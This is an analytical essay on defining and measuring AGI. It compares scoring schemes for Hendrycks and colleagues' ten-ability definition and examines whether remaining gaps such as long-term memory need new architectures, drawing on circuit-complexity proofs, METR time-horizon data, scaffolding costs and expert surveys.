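*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, gives a good deal of credit for a near miss, unlike AGITB, which gives none. A grader adds up a system's marks on ten mental abilities; physical skills don't count. AGI requires a score of 100%, which is supposed to mean that the system is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult.

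### The ten abilities and their tests

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it from more than a century of ability tests, using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory sorts many narrow abilities, such as spotting the rule behind a pattern, into a few broad ones. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

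Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests for machines and graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is out of 10:

| Ability | Examples of what the system has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in American school exams in science, history and social science | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the letters in a word, proofread several pages | 6 | 10 |
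| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to multivariable calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes, plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reorder a list of digits, answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
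| Visual processing | Rotate shapes mentally, draw a horse with eight legs | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from pictures and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not handle. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics but only 28 of the other 70, so it would have scored 40% without those three subjects.

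Nobody appears to have published a full profile of a model released in 2026. The 57% therefore describes the state of AI in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and doesn't measure how much progress is still needed.

Each ability consists of smaller skills, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, includes four points for induction, which the graders test with a set of pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices. A system gets nothing if it does worse than the median person, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. The graders score it once on pictures of the puzzles and once on verbal descriptions, so that a system that is bad at processing images can still earn points for reasoning. Another point is for adaptation, which GPT-5 did not earn. In this test, the system has to sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice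 was right, and detect when the rule changes.

Many of the pass marks come from public benchmarks, but passing a benchmark is usually necessary, not sufficient, to earn the points. Because the definition is the list of tasks, a grader can use better tests as they appear. This makes it harder for a developer to earn the points by training on one dataset, though it leaves more to the grader's judgement.

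It's unclear how well a person would do, because *A Definition of AGI* gives no human total. It acknowledges that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree. Some of the pass marks look demanding. In one memory task, the system must recall at least 90% of 10 to 20 words after two days' worth of other experiences, which many well-educated adults could not do. Others look lenient, such as the 80% pass mark on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott put the human average on part of that test at 88.9%.

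### What an average hides

A system that lacks any one ability entirely can still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason. A system that gets 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still earns nine points, and he doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. The defence of equal weights is that nobody knows how much each ability matters in a machine. Puzzle tests predict how well people do at other mental tasks but may not do so for AI systems, which is a good reason not to copy the weights from human psychology. But equal weights are also a guess, and they count memory storage only as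 much as speed.

This scoring can produce odd rankings. Someone with H.M.'s amnesia and perfect marks on everything else would score about 90%. A blind person with perfect marks on everything else would lose ten points for visual processing and four for visual working memory, and would score at most 86%. Under the working definition, the blind person should rank higher, because they can learn law or accountancy and the person with amnesia can't.

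A high threshold fixes part of this. Khoja's forecast is about a score above 95%, which leaves fewer than five points to lose. No ability can then be at half marks or lower, so each one is partly mandatory:

(9 × 100 + 50) / 10 = 95

A system can still pass while lacking a whole skill within an ability. Associative memory, for example, is worth four points and covers learning multi-step procedures, remembering a user's corrections and connecting names with faces. A model with no associative memory and full marks elsewhere would score 96%, but it could not learn how an office processes its invoices.

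### Means, minimums and pass marks

The arithmetic mean is an example of compensatory scoring, since a strength makes up for a weakness point for point. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, so a low score reduces it much more. The minimum is the score of the weakest ability.

Take an invented system that scores 90 on eight abilities, 60 on another and 10 on the last. The table shows its overall score, and what happens if its developers change one ability:

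| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 79 | 69 | 10 |
| One of the 90s rises to 100 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| The 10 rises to 20 | 80 | 74 | 20 |
| The 10 falls to 0 | 78 | 0 | 0 |

A company can raise an arithmetic mean by working on whichever ability is easiest to improve. With a geometric mean, it gains most by working on its weakest ability. A minimum rises only when the weakest ability improves, so the score would show no progress for years if that ability were also the most difficult to improve.

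Under all-or-nothing scoring with a pass mark of 60 for each ability, the invented system would fail because of its score of 10. This method best suits a list of necessary conditions, but it makes the result depend more on luck. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Retesting a system that narrowly fails one test would help, as long as the examiner announces the rule for retests in advance.

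Fares Fourati proposes a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_n are the scores. M_p is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 (as a limit), and the harmonic mean at p = −1, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, M_p approaches the minimum score. Fourati's measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on it and GPT-4 scores 7%. His calculation used an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the current figure.

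Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 has a zero on one ability and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The result is 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor, which works out to a millionth of a perfect score. A floor of a thousandth would give about 31% and a trillionth about 4%, but no memory test could distinguish between scores this small. The combined measure is less sensitive to the floor and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

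Strict averages also depend on how the author divides the list. If storage and retrieval were a single ability called long-term memory, GPT-5 would get 4 points out of 20 for it and would have no zeros. Its geometric mean over the resulting nine abilities would rise from zero to about 54%.

Fourati supports his figure of 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't measure the same thing. A harder set of puzzles would have lowered GPT-5's results without making his measure any worse. His better argument is that his measure gives more credit for fixing a system's worst weaknesses. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30, the arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

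### Capability contortions

*A Definition of AGI* uses the term *capability contortion* for relying on a strong ability to cover for a missing one. The main example is a long context window. A developer can paste a month of correspondence into it, and the model answers questions as if it remembered the month. Web search can similarly cover for a model's tendency to invent facts.

Contortions matter for scoring because one strength can earn marks under two headings. An examiner who suspects this can run three checks. Suppose an assistant seems to remember everything that a small firm has written to its customers:

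1. *Take away the stand-in.* Start a new session without the correspondence and ask again. The memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* work this way, with a fresh session and no external tools.
2. *Outgrow it.* Give the assistant a month of letters, then a year, then ten years. If the answers get much worse once the letters no longer fit in the context window, the window was doing the remembering.
3. *Watch the cost.* An assistant that rereads every letter before each answer gets slower or more expensive as the letters pile up. A clerk who remembers them doesn't have this problem to anything like the same extent.

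The first check shows that a system relies on a contortion, but not that this should disqualify it. Glasses are a contortion too, in a sense. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The second and third checks test for these problems. If the assistant passed both at the scale of a human career, it would be hard to say what it lacked for practical purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues would still give it no marks for storage, so their score partly measures whether a system has the abilities people have, not just whether it can do the work.

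### Whether the method matters

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects more generally that we can't infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. A generally intelligent system would pass the test, but so might one that had memorised the answers. He argues that it is a fallacy to conclude from a pass that the system is intelligent, just as it would be to conclude that a particular person took the cookies because the jar is empty.

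Tests borrowed from human psychology may not work for AI systems. A vocabulary test is a rough measure of a child's intelligence because children who learn many words tend to be good at other things. But Roitblat points out that a model's vocabulary depends on what its designers gave it.

His best example is the old puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A program could find the right answer by trying every arrangement. Someone with more insight would reach the same answer by noticing that each domino covers one black and one white square, but the two missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

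Under a behavioural standard, it need not matter which method the system used on that board. Roitblat accepts this for tasks that are ends in themselves, such as reading X-rays. But a claim of general intelligence covers tasks the examiner hasn't set, where the method does matter. On a much larger board, trying every arrangement becomes hopeless, while the colour argument works as quickly as before. So the examiner can learn something about the method from behaviour, by changing the problem so that only one of the methods would still work.

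Roitblat is right that no finite set of tests can prove which method a system used. But proof is too high a standard, since we can't prove it about people either. A better standard is whether the rival explanation stays plausible as the tests get more varied. For the ARC puzzles, he imagines a developer generating every pattern that fits the puzzle-maker's constraints and paying people to label them all. A single grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours has 10^900 possible patterns. He suggests that the constraints would reduce this to a manageable number but gives no estimate.

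### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a framework of ten faculties, including generation (producing text, speech or actions) and metacognition (roughly, knowing and monitoring one's own thinking). *A Definition of AGI* has no heading for metacognition; the closest it comes is the four points it gives for not inventing facts.

The blog post *On Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) quotes the testing protocol, in which examiners give a system and a representative sample of adults the same broad set of tasks for each ability. They keep the test items out of the system's training data, then determine where the system falls within the range of human results.

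Scoring a system by its percentile among people avoids the uneven pass marks in *A Definition of AGI*, because human results set the standard on every task. But a percentile shows only how the system compares with people, not whether it can do the task. If most adults are bad at something, such as recalling 20 words two days later, a system can beat the median and still be bad at it.

The larger difference is that *A Definition of AGI* included results, while Google's framework began as a plan for measuring AI systems. Google announced it alongside a public competition to build the tests.

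### Who decides

*A Definition of AGI* has no official judge. Anyone can grade a system and publish the result, and readers can decide whether the grading was reasonable. This is fine for a research debate but less satisfactory if money depends on the answer, especially because the paper's pattern puzzles are private and outsiders can't check the scores on them.

The definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. They had reportedly defined it as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. This threshold is easy to check but has little to do with general intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has generated billions too. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. This took the decision away from OpenAI, which had the most obvious interest in it. Huxiu reports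 that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger. If so, the panel presumably has little left to decide.

A panel of experts still needs a scoring rule, because its members could agree on a system's score for every ability in *A Definition of AGI* and still disagree about whether a total of 94% was enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of several AGI definitions, identifies some of the questions they would have to settle. It credits *A Definition of AGI* with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop the inconvenient ones after seeing the results. But it separates the psychological theory, which is older than the dispute about AGI, from the choices made in applying it to machines, such as the weights. The evidence for the theory doesn't support those choices. The audit also finds it unclear whether a system may wait for a prompt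 each time or has to act without one.

### A scoring checklist

Anyone who publishes a score should record at least the five things below, preferably before testing starts. The right-hand column shows them for GPT-5's score of 57%.

| Item | What to record | GPT-5's 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and setting, which should stay the same for every test. Otherwise a system could earn its reasoning marks in a slow mode and its speed marks in a fast one. | GPT-5 in "Auto" mode |
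| Harness | Tools, stored notes, prompts and number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points for this reason. | Search allowed for current affairs, but no external tools for memory storage or for the test of invented facts |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, and whether they took the same tests with the same help | A "well-educated adult", represented mostly by fixed pass marks |
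| Aggregation rule | The weights and the type of average, along with the full profile | Arithmetic mean of ten equally weighted abilities, profile published |
| Threshold | The total needed, and any minimum for a single ability | 100%, which requires full marks on every ability |

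## Deciding whether a gap needs a new architecture

A low score shows that something is missing, but not what kind of work would fix it. If a model can't recall on Friday what a customer told it on Monday, perhaps nobody trained it to take useful notes, or the software around it gives it nowhere to keep them. It might also need weights that change during use, or a different kind of network. People who say that AGI needs "a new architecture" often don't say which of the simpler explanations they have ruled out.

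### Five kinds of change

Developers can try to close a gap in five ways:

| Change | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More training of the same kind | Train a bigger network, or train for longer, on the same sort of data with the same goal | GPT-3, in essence a much larger GPT-2 |
| New training data or objectives | Keep the network, but change what it learns from or what earns a reward | OpenAI's first reasoning models |
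| Scaffolding | Leave the model alone and change the software around it | Claude Code |
| Weights that keep changing during use | Let the model go on learning after release | Amodei's idea of a model that updates its weights as it reads |
| A new network design | Change which computations the network performs, or what state it carries from one step to the next | The transformer in 2017 |

Of the five kinds of change, more training is the most predictable and so the easiest to plan for, because a model's prediction errors shrink fairly regularly as computing power and data grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, says that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

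The kind of change doesn't determine how big an advance it is. Khoja and Hiscott use the first reasoning models as their example of a standard breakthrough, and that breakthrough was in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this publicly in January 2025 with its reasoning model, R1. It made R1 by further training a network it had released the month before, largely by rewarding correct answers, without changing the network's design.

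Conversely, a new architecture can be a modest advance, and not the kind people have in mind when they say AGI needs one. In a *mixture-of-experts* network, for example, each layer contains many alternative blocks, and only a few of them process any given token. Developers can therefore build much larger models without a matching rise in the computation needed to run them. But this design does not increase the number of layers that a token passes through, as Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey of theoretical results.

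### Where people draw the line

Sarma and colleagues describe two camps. One expects present methods to be sufficient at a larger scale, but allows for tools, written reasoning and small architectural improvements. The other expects scaling to fall short, but some of its members think a few well-chosen innovations, including new training methods, would bridge the gap. So two people could agree about every technical step between here and AGI and still put themselves in opposite camps. For example, they could disagree about whether to call the reasoning models a success for scaling or the sort of innovation needed beyond it.

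Some designs are also hard to classify. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses transformers that run the same layers more times when the input is longer. Under the definition used here, this counts as a new architecture because the network performs a different computation, and the difference matters in theory. An engineer might still call it a tweak, since it needs no new parts or extra weights.

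*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) attributes language models' failures to a combination of their architecture and training, then concludes that only architectural innovation will fix them. But if the combination causes the failures, changing the training alone might be enough.

A claim like "no transformer with fixed weights can do this, whatever its training and tools" avoids most of the confusion, and evidence can count against it. To assess such a claim, we can ask whether anyone has proved it, whether the gap is closing in successive models, whether scaffolding is a practical way to close it, and whether some system of the same design already has the ability.

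### What an impossibility proof covers

The best-known proofs are about a transformer that has to answer immediately. A person given five cups in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them can find the final order by following the instructions one at a time. A transformer reads the whole list at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it does 96 rounds of computation however long the list is.

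Computer scientists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve under three limits, where n is the length of the input:

- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (whether at least half of its inputs are 1), and it can take any number of inputs.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
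- The number of layers of gates is the same for every n.

Earlier proofs showed that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for such transformers when their numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do in practice. In one pass, they can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gates.

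The five-cup problem is outside AC0. Most specialists believe it is also outside TC0, but nobody has proved that, so some versions of the impossibility result depend on a conjecture. The limit also implies that any given network will fail once the input is long enough, but we can't use it to predict whether that happens at 20 instructions or 20,000.

Making the network wider is unlikely to help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, a network of fixed depth would probably need a width that grows faster than any power of the input length n to get beyond TC0. Adding layers is much more efficient. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of n, so that doubling the input length adds only a constant number of layers, the network can solve some problems that are probably outside TC0.

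Writing out intermediate steps, usually called *chain of thought*, also lifts the limit. The model writes down the order of the cups after the first instruction, then runs again with that line in its context. Each pass now has to apply only one instruction to the latest order, which is easy. Li and colleagues prove that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. (Each token's row of numbers has to get slightly longer as n grows.)

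*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a logarithmic number of intermediate steps adds little to what a transformer can compute, while a number proportional to the input length adds considerably more. For a list of 1,000 instructions, the first means writing about ten lines and the second about a thousand.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was adding numbers and taking the remainder after division, which can be done in parallel, and a shallow network managed it without written steps. The other three were combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly and working out the output of a circuit. For these, the transformers needed many layers or failed altogether without written steps, but with written steps a network only had to be deeper than a small threshold.

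Results from language models also support this, though less clearly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model with six billion weights solved 20.6% of school mathematics problems with intermediate steps and 5.2% without them. These problems are short, so the theory doesn't strictly predict failure, but a model with barely enough layers would struggle in this way.

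Anyone who uses the TC0 result against a whole system therefore has to explain why the system can't write down intermediate results. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could even write a ten-line program to simulate moving the cups.

Zhang replies that written steps are "compensatory rather than curative", because they get around the bottleneck without removing it. His opening example is a model that claimed 9.11 was larger than 9.9 but could correctly explain how to compare decimals. He is right that each pass is as limited as before. Each written step also comes from one such pass and may be wrong. But people do long multiplication on paper, and nobody would say they can't multiply. Most entries on a requirement list concern what a system can do, so a right answer reached through written steps counts.

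The reply is stronger when time is short, because a driver can't write out a paragraph before braking. It would also matter if someone showed that general intelligence requires doing the work in a single pass, but that is a structural requirement and needs its own argument. Zhang limits his analysis to models without tools or reasoning scaffolds, so he hasn't shown that a complete system would fail.

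Optimists can misuse these proofs too. Li and colleagues' theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. T steps may also be too many to run in practice if the circuit has a trillion gates.

People also cite the proofs to explain failures that have some other cause. Yuan and colleagues introduce the theoretical limits by citing leading models' poor results on hard mathematics, including GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. But that model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so a limit on answering in one pass can't explain its score. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the same tier, about seven months after Yuan and colleagues' survey appeared.

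### Whether the gap closes in successive models

If each new model with the same architecture narrows a gap, further work on that architecture may be enough to close it. The best data on such progress is for the ability to complete long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives software and research tasks to skilled people and to models. It then estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a person.

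Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method. Researchers run the model on each task about eight times and fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The first three horizons below come from a January 2026 table in METR (2026). The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

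| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

That is about eight doublings in three years. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra's horizon on the new tasks is about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

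The recent time-horizon estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the old task set had few very long tasks, and that the human times for those were often guesses. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) raises another problem, which is that all the tasks involved software engineering or research, although AI abilities vary greatly between types of task.

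None of this casts much doubt on the overall rise, since an error of 20% is small compared with a factor of more than 250. The cause of the rise is less clear, because the table mixes two companies' models, and even within OpenAI, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 includes the switch to training for reasoning. A smooth trend can contain a breakthrough, so this one doesn't show that more training of the same kind was enough. It is better evidence that developers didn't need an entirely new kind of machine.

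### The arithmetic of reliability

A 50% horizon is a generous standard, because few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success at about four hours. That is a quarter of its 50% horizon, h, of 16 hours, which fits the curve with β equal to 1. With the same β, the horizon at 99% success would be h/99, or about ten minutes. That figure is too far from the data to be trusted, but it shows how much the choice of standard matters.

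A simpler model treats a task as a chain of steps that the system gets right independently, with probability p each time, and never goes back to. For an 80% chance of getting through 100 steps,

p^100 = 0.8, so p = 0.8^(1/100) ≈ 0.9978

If a task has 100 steps, every step must succeed, and errors are independent, a system needs to get about 99.78% of its steps right to have an 80% chance of finishing. For a 50% chance it needs only 99.31%. Going from 50% to 80% therefore means cutting the error rate by about two thirds, from 0.69% to 0.22%. An 80% chance on a 1,000-step task would require an error rate of about 0.02%.

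Yuan and colleagues argue that compounding errors like these are a basic obstacle for transformers that wider networks and more data can't overcome. The arithmetic alone doesn't support that. It implies that a task ten times as long needs one-tenth the error rate, which is demanding, but there is no length at which this suddenly becomes impossible.

The model also leaves out error correction. If a system gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs 78% of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.22%, and it completes 100 steps about 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

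### Messier work

Naam thinks METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. From data that OpenAI and Google released on their own research, he estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

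Part of the difference comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a skilled programmer who is new to the code, and someone who already knows it may be up to ten times faster. Naam's other explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark, and those tend to be tidier than ordinary work.

Even so, the gap is closing on OpenAI's own tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures put the 50% horizon at perhaps two or three hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon. In METR's data for Mythos Preview, the ratio was nearer four. Failure in real work seems to depend less on the task's length and more on its kind. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs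 but only 25% at writing code for running finished models.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

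These failures are too new to show a trend, but the way models are trained is a plausible explanation. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. They can't easily do that for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. If that is the cause, the gap calls for a new training objective. The gap would look more like an architectural problem if researchers found a good way to reward judgement and the models still didn't improve.

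### What scaffolding costs

If scaffolding closes a gap, the model itself didn't need to change. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its reasoning between requests, so for those puzzles at least, the missing part was external memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers can't use this harness. That makes the comparison between companies unfair, but it doesn't change what Astra can do.

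Part of the cost of scaffolding is computing. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and nearly $6 million. These figures cover all use of agents, so they don't isolate the cost of scaffolding, and list prices are higher than OpenAI's own costs. Still, the amounts are large enough that a claim that a system "works with enough scaffolding" is incomplete without the price.

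Repeated attempts are a simple case. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is

1 − 0.54³ ≈ 84%

By paying for up to three attempts, the developer gets better than 80% reliability from a model that fails more often than not. However, someone or something has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy when the output is a program that must pass a set of tests and very hard when it is a research plan. The attempts also aren't really independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task once is likely to misunderstand it again.

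Tools raise a similar problem, because the model has to recognize when it needs one. The model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9 could have used a calculator, but it showed no uncertainty about its answer. Zhang argues that all such remedies depend on an awareness of their own limits that current models lack. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by automatically sending every calculation to a calculator. This works because people know in advance what arithmetic looks like, but it is much less useful in an unfamiliar domain, where nobody can list the likely mistakes beforehand.

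The things to check are whether the scaffolding needs more computation as the work goes on, as with the assistant that rereads every letter, and whether a person has to rebuild it for each domain. If a developer has to write special software for the system to run a greenhouse, and different software for it to process insurance claims, the developer is supplying much of the general intelligence.

### A system that has already done it

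The quickest way to refute "no transformer can do this" is to find one that clearly does it. Failures, however many, leave the question open, as BERT's failure with pronouns did. The success must be at the full task, since a model that remembers a conversation for an hour doesn't show that a model of the same design could remember it for a year.

This test is hard to use, mainly because leading laboratories seldom publish their architectures. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's architecture, size and training method from its 2023 technical report, partly because of competition. Since then, outsiders have often been unable to tell whether a gain came from more training, a new objective or a changed network. For example, the improvement from GPT-5.2 Pro to Astra on FrontierMath came so quickly that a complete redesign seems unlikely, but OpenAI could easily have made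 smaller changes to the network in that time.

Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence about scaling to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle new kinds of problems. But these runs would clearly show the effect of scale only if the company changed nothing else. A company that spends $10 billion will presumably use every improvement it has, and if it keeps them secret, outsiders may attribute the resulting gains to scale.

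Even invited inspectors can't always publish what they learn. In 2026, METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

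The dispute over that report also shows how hard it is to assign causes. Naam writes that METR found Anthropic's internal measure of capability rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. A reader without the redacted evidence can't easily decide between them, let alone work out how much of the acceleration came from changes to the network.

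Open-weight models partly get around this secrecy, because their design has to be public for other people to run them. If one of them is an ordinary transformer and has the disputed ability, then the ability doesn't need a new architecture. Open-weight models tend to be weaker than the best private ones, so this evidence may come late. Without it, we can conclude only that the gap has closed by unknown means. That is enough to judge whether a system meets a requirement, but not to forecast whether the next gap will close in the same way.

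### Surveys and past predictions

Since outsiders lack direct evidence, many people rely on expert opinion. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey is good evidence that most researchers at the time were not confident in scaling. It is weaker evidence that AGI needs a new network, because "current approaches" could mean several things. Respondents might have answered "unlikely" because they expected better training objectives and lasting memory to be enough, or because they thought the field should abandon neural networks altogether. The survey also predates most of the progress in METR's table. It would be more useful to ask researchers which of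 the five kinds of change AGI needs.

Other surveys ask about dates, and the estimates are not very stable. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of several thousand AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The heads of AI companies know the unpublished designs but have a commercial interest in them. Critics may have a stake as well. Yann LeCun, who thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence, has his own alternative design to promote.

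Old predictions are useful because some of them have since met the evidence. In 2020 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that no successor to GPT-3 built as a transformer might ever be capable of certain things that AGI seems to require. He put his confidence as "very low" and nearly deleted the post. He suspected three deficiencies:

- Transformers would need far more examples than people do to form a new concept and add it permanently to their picture of the world.
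- The fixed number of layers would put a ceiling on how long they could deliberate, whereas people can do better by thinking for longer.
- They would only be imitating the kind of search that he thought brains perform, so they would behave strangely in unusual cases.

The claim about deliberation has held up least well. Byrnes was right that a single pass is limited, but a model can think for longer by writing intermediate steps, and reasoning models get much of their strength from doing so. This required new training, not a new architecture. The claim about forming permanent concepts is still in dispute, because the weights normally stay fixed after release. The claim about unusual cases was the vaguest, and Byrnes was least sure of it.

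In 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume he still agreed with most of the post, but he didn't say which parts he had given up. One of the post's side points has held up rather well. He observed that a network able to imitate any procedure in principle might be hopelessly slow at it, perhaps a million times slower than a program written for the purpose. The same applies to Li and colleagues' theorem, since a transformer that needed a trillion written steps to solve a problem would be unable to solve it for most purposes.

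## Keeping what is learned after training

People who say AGI needs a new kind of network most often point to memory, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Such models lack *continual learning*, the ability to learn from new experience during use without losing what they already learned. Khoja and Hiscott called this the most uncertain of the gaps they found in GPT-5, in both how and when developers will close it.

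### A version that examiners could test

The requirement could read:

> After six weeks of use, the system shall perform a skill that someone taught it in the first week, without further teaching and with no decline in its earlier skills.

The second condition is the new one. It is no use learning to process insurance claims if the lessons ruin the system's bookkeeping. To check it, an examiner needs a grid of results, where R_{i,j} is the score on skill j after the system has learned skill i. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight methods, summarises such a grid with a measure called backward transfer:

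BWT = [(R_{K,1} − R_{1,1}) + … + (R_{K,K−1} − R_{K−1,K−1})] / (K − 1)

K is the number of skills, taught one after another. Each bracket compares the final score on a skill with the score immediately after the lessons on that skill. If a system handles 90% of claims correctly after its first week, then learns to run a greenhouse and afterwards handles 70% correctly, it has lost 20 points on claims.

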